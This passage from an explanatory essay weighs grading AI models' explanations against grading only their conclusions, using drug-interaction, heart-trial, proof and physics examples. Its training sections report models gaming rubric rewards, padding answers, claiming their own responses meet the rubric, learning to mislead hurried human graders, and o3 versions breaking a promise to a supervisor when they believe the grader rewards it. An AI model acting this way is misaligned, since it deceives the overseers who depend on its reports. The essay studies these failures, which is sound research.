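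gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers predict 70% of the decisions correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, they gain 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gain for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations therefore help predict how a model will behave, but they provide less than half of the possible improvement. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, while a perfect predictor could have reached 78% despite this randomness.

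Much of that information may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model family's model that had given the same answer. The gain, initially 30% to 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop suggests that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions, but most of the gain came from the kind of reasoning that another model could supply.

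Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions of general knowledge and also found that people and judge models predicted a model's answers to altered questions better after reading its explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. Explanations that the model wrote after answering helped at least as much as reasoning it wrote beforehand. An explanation written afterwards cannot have produced the answer, so an explanation can be useful for prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer.

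An explanation can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of Mayne and colleagues' cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. An ethics teacher might well give the first explanation full marks, even though it implies that the model would let the car continue in the second case too.

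All of these methods compare outputs with other outputs. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that many faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than whether they match its internal computation. Consistency may be enough for an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour, but it does not establish what caused a particular answer.

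### Why the text may be worth grading anyway

Someone who takes simvastatin needs to know whether the juice is safe, which doesn't depend on how the model reached its advice. The juice blocks the enzyme whether or not the model used that fact to reach answer C. People likewise judge a textbook's explanation by whether it is right, without asking how the author came to believe it. A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem even if the model guessed the theorem first.

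This is a good defence of grading expressed reasoning when a reader will act on the text or learn from it. A false mechanism, such as the one in answer D, can harm the reader even if it accurately reflects the model's computation, and the reader can benefit from a true one that the model added as an afterthought. The same applies to a pupil who reads a model's explanation of why the sum of two odd numbers is even. But if the pupil asks further questions, the model also has to be able to use what it explained.

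The defence assumes that somebody can check the text, but the reader may not be able to. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The laypeople rated the models about equally for trustworthiness, clarity and practicality. The groups were small and rated different qualities, but the result is a reason to have experts grade explanations before patients rely on them.

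The defence fails when an evaluator uses the explanations to infer what a model will do with other inputs. A hospital might read a hundred sound explanations that cite cholesterol and blood pressure, and conclude that the model bases its decisions on those. If the patient's age actually determines many of the decisions, the explanations could all be medically correct and the model could still treat older patients in ways nobody expected. The hospital would find out only by changing the ages and seeing whether the decisions change.

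Even for a reader who wants only advice, checking the explanation offers less protection when several answers are defensible. For simvastatin, the facts about the enzyme strongly favour one answer, so a reader who checks them has checked most of what matters. On the refugee vote, a model could tailor its recommendation to the user's politics and support it with only true statements. The reader could verify every statement and still not know that a user with different politics would have received the opposite recommendation.

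## What happens when models are trained to earn credit for explanations?

Evaluators usually grade finished models, but developers can also use the grades to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several responses to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. If a judge model sometimes accepts "because the two interact" as an explanation, the mistake makes a test score slightly too high, but during training it teaches the model to write more answers like B.

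### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* depends on the reasoning. Suppose a model answers the grapefruit question eight times and gives answers A, C, D and E twice each. The table compares an outcome reward of 1 for sound advice with the ten-point rubric used earlier. The further an answer's reward is above or below the average, the more strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

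| Answer | Outcome reward | Difference from average | Rubric score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid the juice | 1 | +0.25 | 0.40 | −0.025 |
| C: avoid it, with the enzyme explained | 1 | +0.25 | 1.00 | +0.575 |
| D: avoid it, because of the acid | 1 | +0.25 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| E: the enzyme is blocked, so the drug is weaker | 0 | −0.75 | 0.20 | −0.225 |

The outcome reward encourages the acid story in D as much as the correct explanation in C. The rubric encourages only C, but it still ranks E above D. A developer would want to fix that ranking before training a model on the rubric.

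Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the problem with outcome rewards in a formula of the same form as the earlier one for guessing. If α is the probability of sound reasoning, which always succeeds, and ε is the probability that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer, then

expected outcome reward = α + ε(1 − α)

With α at 0.6, a model that raises ε from 0.2 to 0.5 increases its expected reward from 0.68 to 0.80 without reasoning soundly any more often.

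In one example, the model had to find the smallest number of weighings that would identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the model's deductions from that weighing were worthless. It still gave the correct answer, two, and would have received the full outcome reward. In a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, Claude judged that 26% of those with correct answers contained flawed reasoning.

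In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on a model's reasoning steps with feedback on only its final answer. Both gave similar rates of correct answers on school-level problems, but getting sound steps as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system cut the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

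Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems and used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. When it chose the best of many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. They used the scores only to choose between solutions and did not test what would happen if a model were trained against them.

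Human labels for every step are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often it reached the right answer. These labels are cheaper, but they still depend on final answers, so a false step that often leads to the right answer gets a good score. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 made large gains with rewards for correct final answers, which a program can check with very little computation.

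### Process scores as a filter

Ye and colleagues tried a compromise, adding the process score to the outcome reward, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions. The process score was an average over steps, so the model could raise it by adding easy steps. The model was less accurate than one trained on the outcome reward alone.

Their alternative, called PROF, uses the process scores only to choose which responses the model learns from:

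1. The model writes more responses to each problem than it needs, for example 16 when training will use 8.
2. A program checks the final answers and divides the responses into correct and incorrect ones.
3. A process reward model scores every step, and the program averages the scores for each response. It deducts points from responses with only one step or too many.
4. The program decides how many of each group to keep, as close to half and half as the numbers allow.
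5. From the correct group, it keeps the responses with the best process scores. From the incorrect group, it keeps either a random selection or those with the worst process scores.
6. The model trains on the remaining responses with the ordinary outcome reward.

Padding can still help a solution pass the filter, but it doesn't increase the reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

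| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Process score added to reward | Filter on correct responses | Filter on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The better version of the filter raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. It requires more computation, but the 7B model still did better with it than with outcome training when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

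Before training, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found flaws in 26% of the model's correct responses. After training, it found flaws in 8% of correct responses from the outcome-trained model and 6% of those from the filtered model. The samples differ, but outcome training alone seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning that the judge could detect, and the filter removed a little more.

The filter is also imprecise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The share of flawed responses would therefore have fallen from 26% before filtering to about 18% after.

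Another comparison favours the filter more clearly. Ye and colleagues took problems that both trained models had solved and restarted the solutions from each step, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The filtered model's steps led to correct answers more often on all five tests, by 9 to 37 percentage points. This suggests that its steps were more useful for reaching the answer, though it doesn't directly show that they were valid.

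### A reward for connecting causes to conclusions

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward for requests that have no single correct answer, unlike mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small model first sorts each request into one of six types, one of which covers "why" and "how" questions. GPT-5 then uses instructions for that type to write a rubric for the request. The rubric is written once, before training starts, so the same criteria apply to every response to that request.

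For "why" and "how" questions, the instructions call for criteria that check whether "intermediate mechanisms truly connect the starting conditions to the final conclusion". A list of related concepts is not enough. Other criteria should check that the response does not treat a correlation as a cause and that its examples help explain the mechanism. The completeness of the causal chain should carry high weight.

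The instructions also warn against criteria that a model could satisfy with keywords, templates or sheer length. GPT-5 should include few criteria that every reasonable answer meets, because the model being trained learns from differences between responses. A rubric for the grapefruit question should therefore give little weight to whether the answer mentions an enzyme.

A judge model marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, from 1 to 3, and mark *vᵢ*, the rubric score is

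*s*ᵣ = Σ*wᵢvᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

The judge also gives the whole response a mark out of 10, which becomes an overall score *s*₉ between 0 and 1. If the request contains requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share that the response meets is a third score, *s*ₖ. The reward is

*R* = (*s*ᵣ + *s*ₖ + α*s*₉) ÷ (2 + α)

or, if there is nothing for a program to check,

*R* = (*s*ᵣ + α*s*₉) ÷ (1 + α)

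Here α is the weight of the overall score, not the probability in the earlier formula. It falls from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps because responses become more alike in general quality, and the detailed criteria then distinguish them better.

Suppose a grapefruit rubric gives a weight of 3 to the advice, 3 to the link between the enzyme and the drug level, and 2 to the risk of muscle damage. A response says to avoid the juice because it blocks an enzyme and more of the drug gets into the blood. It doesn't say what the enzyme does or mention muscle damage, so it might earn "yes" for the advice, "part" for the link and "no" for the risk. Its rubric score is (3 + 1.5 + 0) ÷ 8, or 0.56. With an overall mark of 7 out of 10, its reward is 0.63 at the start of training and 0.56 at the end.

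Weng and colleagues trained four models this way, and each improved on average across five tests of writing and following instructions.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 60.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 63.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.7 | 65.4 |

In a separate comparison on three of the tests, the rubric score alone raised the first model's average from 40.3 to 47.2. Adding the overall score brought it to 47.8, and adding the program's checks brought it to 49.9. Three volunteers, who were ordinary users rather than experts, also compared 150 pairs of responses from this model before and after training, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained version won 51% of the pairs, lost 9%, and tied the rest.

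These results don't isolate the effect of the mechanism criteria. Weng and colleagues removed whole components of the reward to see what each contributed, but never compared models trained with and without the criteria about causal links. The 13,000 training requests came from collections about following instructions, writing and making decisions, so "why" questions were probably a minority. None of the five tests measures whether an explanation is correct. GPT-5 also wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, so if it misunderstood a mechanism, the reward would favour explanations with the same mistake.

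### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A training reward can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. One judge model supplied the reward, and three stronger ones graded the same responses as a check. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three stronger judges rejected.

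| Training judge | Subject | New credits rejected by all three stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When the model was trained with the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. In about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the judge accepted a response that met only part of the criterion. In about one in six, the response made the main claim but left out the required reason or qualification. Answer B gets credit for an explanation through this same mistake, and in training the model was rewarded each time the judge made it.

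The rubrics were also at fault, so a better judge did not solve the whole problem. When the three strong judges used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 86% of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

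About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking that a statement was true. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this pattern doesn't prove that the unbalanced weights caused the decline.

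*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests a different cause, which is scoring responses by adding up points. In a medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, training raised the score on detailed HealthBench rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on separate criteria written by physicians, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover, for example, whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In this experiment too, a judge model applied the criteria, so physicians influenced the result only by writing them.

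Before training began, the researchers could see that the reward might favor mentioning rubric items over giving important advice. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. If every criterion earns the same credit regardless of difficulty, a model gains most by satisfying the easy ones.

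Mechanism criteria should resist this better because a response can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term. Results from the same study's science rubrics, which required things like derivations, partly support this. In 195 of 300 cases, naming an item did not change the reward. But a measure of how appropriate the answers were still fell by 11.2 points in science, compared with 28.9 in medicine. The science rubrics rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for, and the model learned to supply it. A model trained on the grapefruit rubric could likewise explain the enzyme correctly but make the advice hard to find among several paragraphs of pharmacology.

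Models can also earn credit by claiming that their responses are correct or satisfy the rubric, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. At one point in training, all eight responses to the same question received full marks on 41% of the questions. When every response gets the same rubric score, that score can't train the model to favor one over another.

### Learning to convince the grader

Human graders can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then had people judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. Training models to write explanations that satisfy hurried readers could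 have the same effect.

These models may have learned persuasive habits without any idea of a grader. A more capable model may work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training.

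The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

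| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

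The result from Højmark and colleagues bears on what a developer can infer from a high rubric score, although it concerns one training run and they did not study explanations. A model that explains the enzyme because that explanation is true will write the same answer as a model that does so because the rubric rewards it. Their answers would differ if the second model came to believe that its grader would score the acid explanation higher.

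### What helps against gaming

Trained models often write too much. One remedy is to deduct points for length, as *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a test based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, does. This helps when comparing finished models, because padding no longer raises a model's score. It is less clear that shorter answers fix the training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length in one version of its experiment, and the answers became 42% shorter but hardly better. A deduction for length might work differently from this limit.

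Changing how the criteria were combined helped more. In one version, related criteria formed a group that earned credit only if the response met all of them. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrote each group and added a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if the response has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

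| Reward used in training | Score on detailed rubrics | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

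All of these rewards still left the model far below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. Groups limit the damage, but the points for different groups add up, so adding material continues to raise the score.

For the grapefruit rubric, grouping would award the 6 points for the mechanism only if all three links are present. Suppose a model states each of the other two links with a probability of 20%. Adding the third link then gains it 6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.24 points on average, instead of the usual 2. If the probabilities are 90%, the third link is worth 4.86 points. Grouping therefore rewards completing the chain much more than stating an isolated fact about enzymes. But a weak model may almost never complete the chain, and then it has nothing to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses received identical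 rewards.

The failure clauses are the closest test of negative items, such as a penalty for attributing the interaction to acid. Before training, a response that recommended a needless high-risk test lost no points under the ordinary rubric and 5.8 points under ProRubric. After training, the clauses accounted for about 2 points on the physicians' criteria, which is no more than the variation between runs. The clauses clearly change which faults lower the reward, but the evidence that they change what a model learns is weak. A negative item also works only if the judge can recognise the fault, and a judge that finds the acid explanation plausible won't apply the penalty.

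Requiring a judge to show its evidence can make it harder to fool. The stricter grading in *OPD Before RL* requires the judge to quote the text that satisfies each criterion, then checks the quotation. For a mechanism criterion, the judge would have to quote a sentence explaining what the enzyme does, and answer B has no such sentence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training.

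Some remedies appear to work only because they slow training. In the ProRubric experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model restored the score on the physicians' criteria, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. *Rubric Dropout* therefore tracks the training reward alongside a stronger judge's score. A useful remedy should keep the reward rising without letting the judge's score fall behind.

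A developer can also stop training before the damage grows. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, long after the stronger judges' scores had peaked, so it gave no warning. They found a cheaper signal by having the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely the model would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked at about the same time.

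With mathematical proofs, a more ambitious remedy is possible: training the judge as well. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a judge on proofs that experts had scored, then used it to reward a model for writing proofs. The judge had to list a proof's faults and score it. At first, the judge's reward depended on whether its score matched the experts', so it could invent faults and still earn full credit if the score was right. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and made the judge's reward depend on that too.

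## When is it better to grade only the conclusion?

A program that compares a number with an answer key costs almost nothing to run and gives no credit for padding or confident wording, which models learned to produce in several of the training experiments. Evaluators therefore need a good reason to grade explanations as well, and they don't have one for every question.

### A plausible mechanism for a harmful treatment

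Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death and notes that doctors often prescribed drugs for them. The reasoning, which seemed sound, was that the extra beats make a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm more likely, so drugs that suppress them should save lives.

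The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that conclusion by counting deaths. Doctors first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug suppressed entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The drugs therefore did what the mechanism required, at least at first. Yet according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at about two and a half times the rate of patients on placebo.

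| Result after an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary: deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Preliminary: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final: deaths from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The final figures, summarized in Journal Watch, imply about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the interim results "especially surprising" because these patients started with only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

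If an evaluator had asked a model before the trial whether such a patient should take flecainide, a cardiologist might well have written a rubric with one item for each link. A response that recited the links would have earned full marks, while one that advised against the drug because no trial had shown that it saved lives would have lost the points for both the advice and the mechanism.

This is a weaker argument for grading only the conclusion than it seems, because the same cardiologist would have written the answer key and marked yes as correct. Final-answer grading would therefore have rewarded the same harmful advice. The trial is a better argument against giving credit for a mechanism without asking how well anyone has tested its links. People with extra beats died more often, but that would also be true if a badly damaged heart caused both the beats and the deaths. A separate item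 asking for evidence that suppressing the beats prevents deaths would have exposed this gap, because nobody yet knew whether it did.

### Trials and mechanisms in medicine

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to rely on the best available research, ranks randomised trials near the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. The heart trial shows why. A mechanism describes one route from a drug to an outcome, but a drug may act by several. A trial that counts deaths measures their combined effect, including any routes that nobody has thought of. Each link in a chain of reasoning also adds doubt. If each of four independent links is 90% likely to be right, the whole chain is only 66% likely to be right.

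Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that the health sciences base causal claims on both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that connects them, and that an account of causes in terms of only one of these does not adequately explain those claims. Philosophers have since debated a strong version of this idea, that researchers need both kinds of evidence to establish that a drug causes an outcome.

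Two things can occur together by chance or because of a common cause, but knowing a mechanism that links them makes both explanations less likely. Knowing the mechanism also helps show who else a result applies to. The preliminary report on the heart drugs concludes that patients with few or no symptoms should not take encainide or flecainide, but leaves open whether the results apply to other patients. Two years later, the investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, so they had little basis for predicting who else was at risk.

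But the same trial is a problem for the view that both kinds of evidence are necessary. Doctors had good reason to stop prescribing the drugs to these patients before anyone could explain the harm. A defender can fairly answer that researchers need only good reason to think some mechanism exists, and that a drug that alters the heart's rhythm could plausibly disturb it fatally. But this weaker requirement gives little support to a rubric that requires every step of the explanation.

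The choice depends on the question. If it asks whether a treatment works and good trials exist, the conclusion should match the trials, and no explanation should make up for a conclusion that doesn't. If it asks about a drug or patient that no trial has covered, the mechanism is often the best guide, as it would have been for pravastatin before anyone tested it with grapefruit juice.

When nobody knows the mechanism, a criterion that requires an explanation rewards responses that make one up. In 1991, a response that confidently explained how flecainide kills could have scored higher than one that admitted nobody knew. An evaluator can prevent this by giving the points to responses that say the mechanism is unknown and deducting points for made-up explanations.

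### A proof that nobody can read through

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had used the company's model, Claude, to find the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

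The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
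3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof-checking programs in different programming languages accepted it.

One of those programs finished in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two others come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. People had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but they did not have to follow the proof.

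A criterion for explanation would add no evidence that the hypothesis is true. An expert reading 60,000 pages of prose would be far more likely than the programs to miss an error. A rubric that gave most of its points for clarity could even rank this proof below a readable but wrong one.

If the mechanism in mathematics is the series of steps that proves the result, the Lean files already contain it, but in a form that no reader can use. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that many mathematicians doubt that such proofs are useful, because they want a proof to teach them something.

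Work on a readable version began at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) had posted a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen statements, none of which it fully proves. On 25 November, a shortened Lean proof appeared, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

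A computer accepts both the long proof and the short one, so a grader who checks only validity can't tell them apart, though a mathematician who wants to learn from them can. A criterion for explanation would measure that difference, which matters to the reader but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. The criterion would also be hard to apply so soon, because a grader needs a reference explanation and no expert had worked one out yet. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that "will help explain the new ideas in this proof".

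### Answers that are too hard to guess

Most questions have no formal proof, but some have answers that a model could hardly reach by luck. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They graded only the final answers and designed the problems to make this reliable.

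One problem is to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The natural answer is a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. To avoid the errors a judge model might make in deciding whether two versions were equivalent, Chandra and colleagues specified values for the quantities in the problem and asked for the rate at two different axion masses. Answers like these need almost no correction for guessing, unlike answers to multiple-choice tests.

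Unsound reasoning also tended to produce wrong numbers. In a problem about four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them. A grader could catch this mistake from the final number alone.

The strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the solutions were corrected, all of these answers turned out to be right. A reference explanation based on the faulty solutions would have contained the same errors, and a judge that followed it would have marked down Astra's correct steps as well as its correct answers.

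Still, the mismatched numbers showed only that one of the two solutions was wrong, and people had to re-examine the work to find out which. Grading the final answer was enough to produce a score, but the score would have been too low without that check.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for deriving published results in physics and extending them to new conditions, raises the more general objection that agreement on a number does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. That is true, and it matters to a physicist who wants to reuse the argument. For someone who only wants to know how often a model can solve such problems, the risk seems small. In the physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, only about 1% of the correct answers had no valid argument behind them.

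### Short answers and expensive experts

Suppose the person taking simvastatin asks, "Grapefruit juice, yes or no?" Answer A, which only says to avoid it, does what the user asked, but it scores just 40% on the ten-point rubric.

An evaluator can avoid penalising brevity by grading the first reply only on its advice, then asking "Why?" and applying the mechanism items to the second reply. This tests whether the model can explain the interaction without requiring it to do so every time. One sentence of explanation may still be worth including in the first reply, because a user who hears only "no" may decide that it's fine to drink the juice at breakfast and take the tablet at bedtime.

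Expert time is a more serious obstacle. Experts spent about 2,550 hours on the questions and rubrics for PLawBench, a legal benchmark. Final-answer grading also takes work, because somebody has to write problems with hard-to-guess answers and check the key. But after that, a program can grade any number of models with almost no extra work, while experts who grade explanations have to start again with every new model.

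A sensible compromise is often to grade every conclusion and have experts read a random sample of the explanations. If they read 100 explanations behind correct answers and find 5 unsound, the true rate of unsound explanations behind correct answers is probably between 2% and 11%. An evaluator who can tolerate a rate in that range can rely on the conclusions for the rest of the test. Each model needs a new sample, since a weaker model may reach more of its correct answers by luck.

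### When there is no answer to check

Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a question worth answering. In their experience, current AI agents do not share physicists' taste in questions. Final-answer grading can't measure taste the way it measures a calculation, because nobody has an independent answer key for which questions are worth answering.

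In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used researchers' preferences as the correct answers because whether a proposal would reduce the risks from future AI systems is largely a matter of forecasting.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The scoring and discussion took each researcher 150 minutes for every five sets of three proposals, or about 90 hours in total.

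The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of others 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterward, they matched 49% of the time, so exchanging reasons did not by itself raise agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues built the final test from these, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher's scores would agree 77% of the time.

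The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this result is only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

A score like this shows little about what went wrong, and here the models' reasons were more informative. Baig and colleagues also asked for about 100 words of justification for each choice. When both proposals responded to the same research question, 42% of the justifications suggested that the model had mainly judged how well each proposal answered that question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, which supports this explanation, though the test covered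 only 18 pairs.

The reasons also give experts something to discuss when they disagree about the choice. An expert can check whether a proposal contains the experiment that a model praises, or whether an earlier study already did it. But the experts may still disagree about how much each reason should count, so an evaluator who reports a score should also report how often they agree.

### Matching the grading to the question

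When a question fits more than one row of the table below, the evaluator has to consider what people will do with the response. A physicist who needs one number and a student who needs to learn the method may ask for the same calculation, but only the student needs a grader to read the working.

| Type of question | Example | Suitable grading |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with an answer that is hard to guess | How fast do axions turn into light in this solid? | Final answer only, with a second look at the key when a strong model disagrees with it |
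| Theorem with a formal proof | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | A computer checks the proof, and experts check the formal statement |
| Few possible answers and a well-understood mechanism | Is grapefruit juice a problem with simvastatin? | Conclusion and mechanism, with one item for each link |
| Treatment that good trials have tested | Should this patient take flecainide after a heart attack? | Conclusion against the trials, with a separate item for evidence |
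| Established result with an unknown mechanism | Why did flecainide raise deaths, as of 1991? | Evidence, with credit for saying that the cause is unknown and a penalty for inventing one |
| Request for a short answer | Grapefruit juice, yes or no? | Conclusion only, with the explanation tested in a follow-up |
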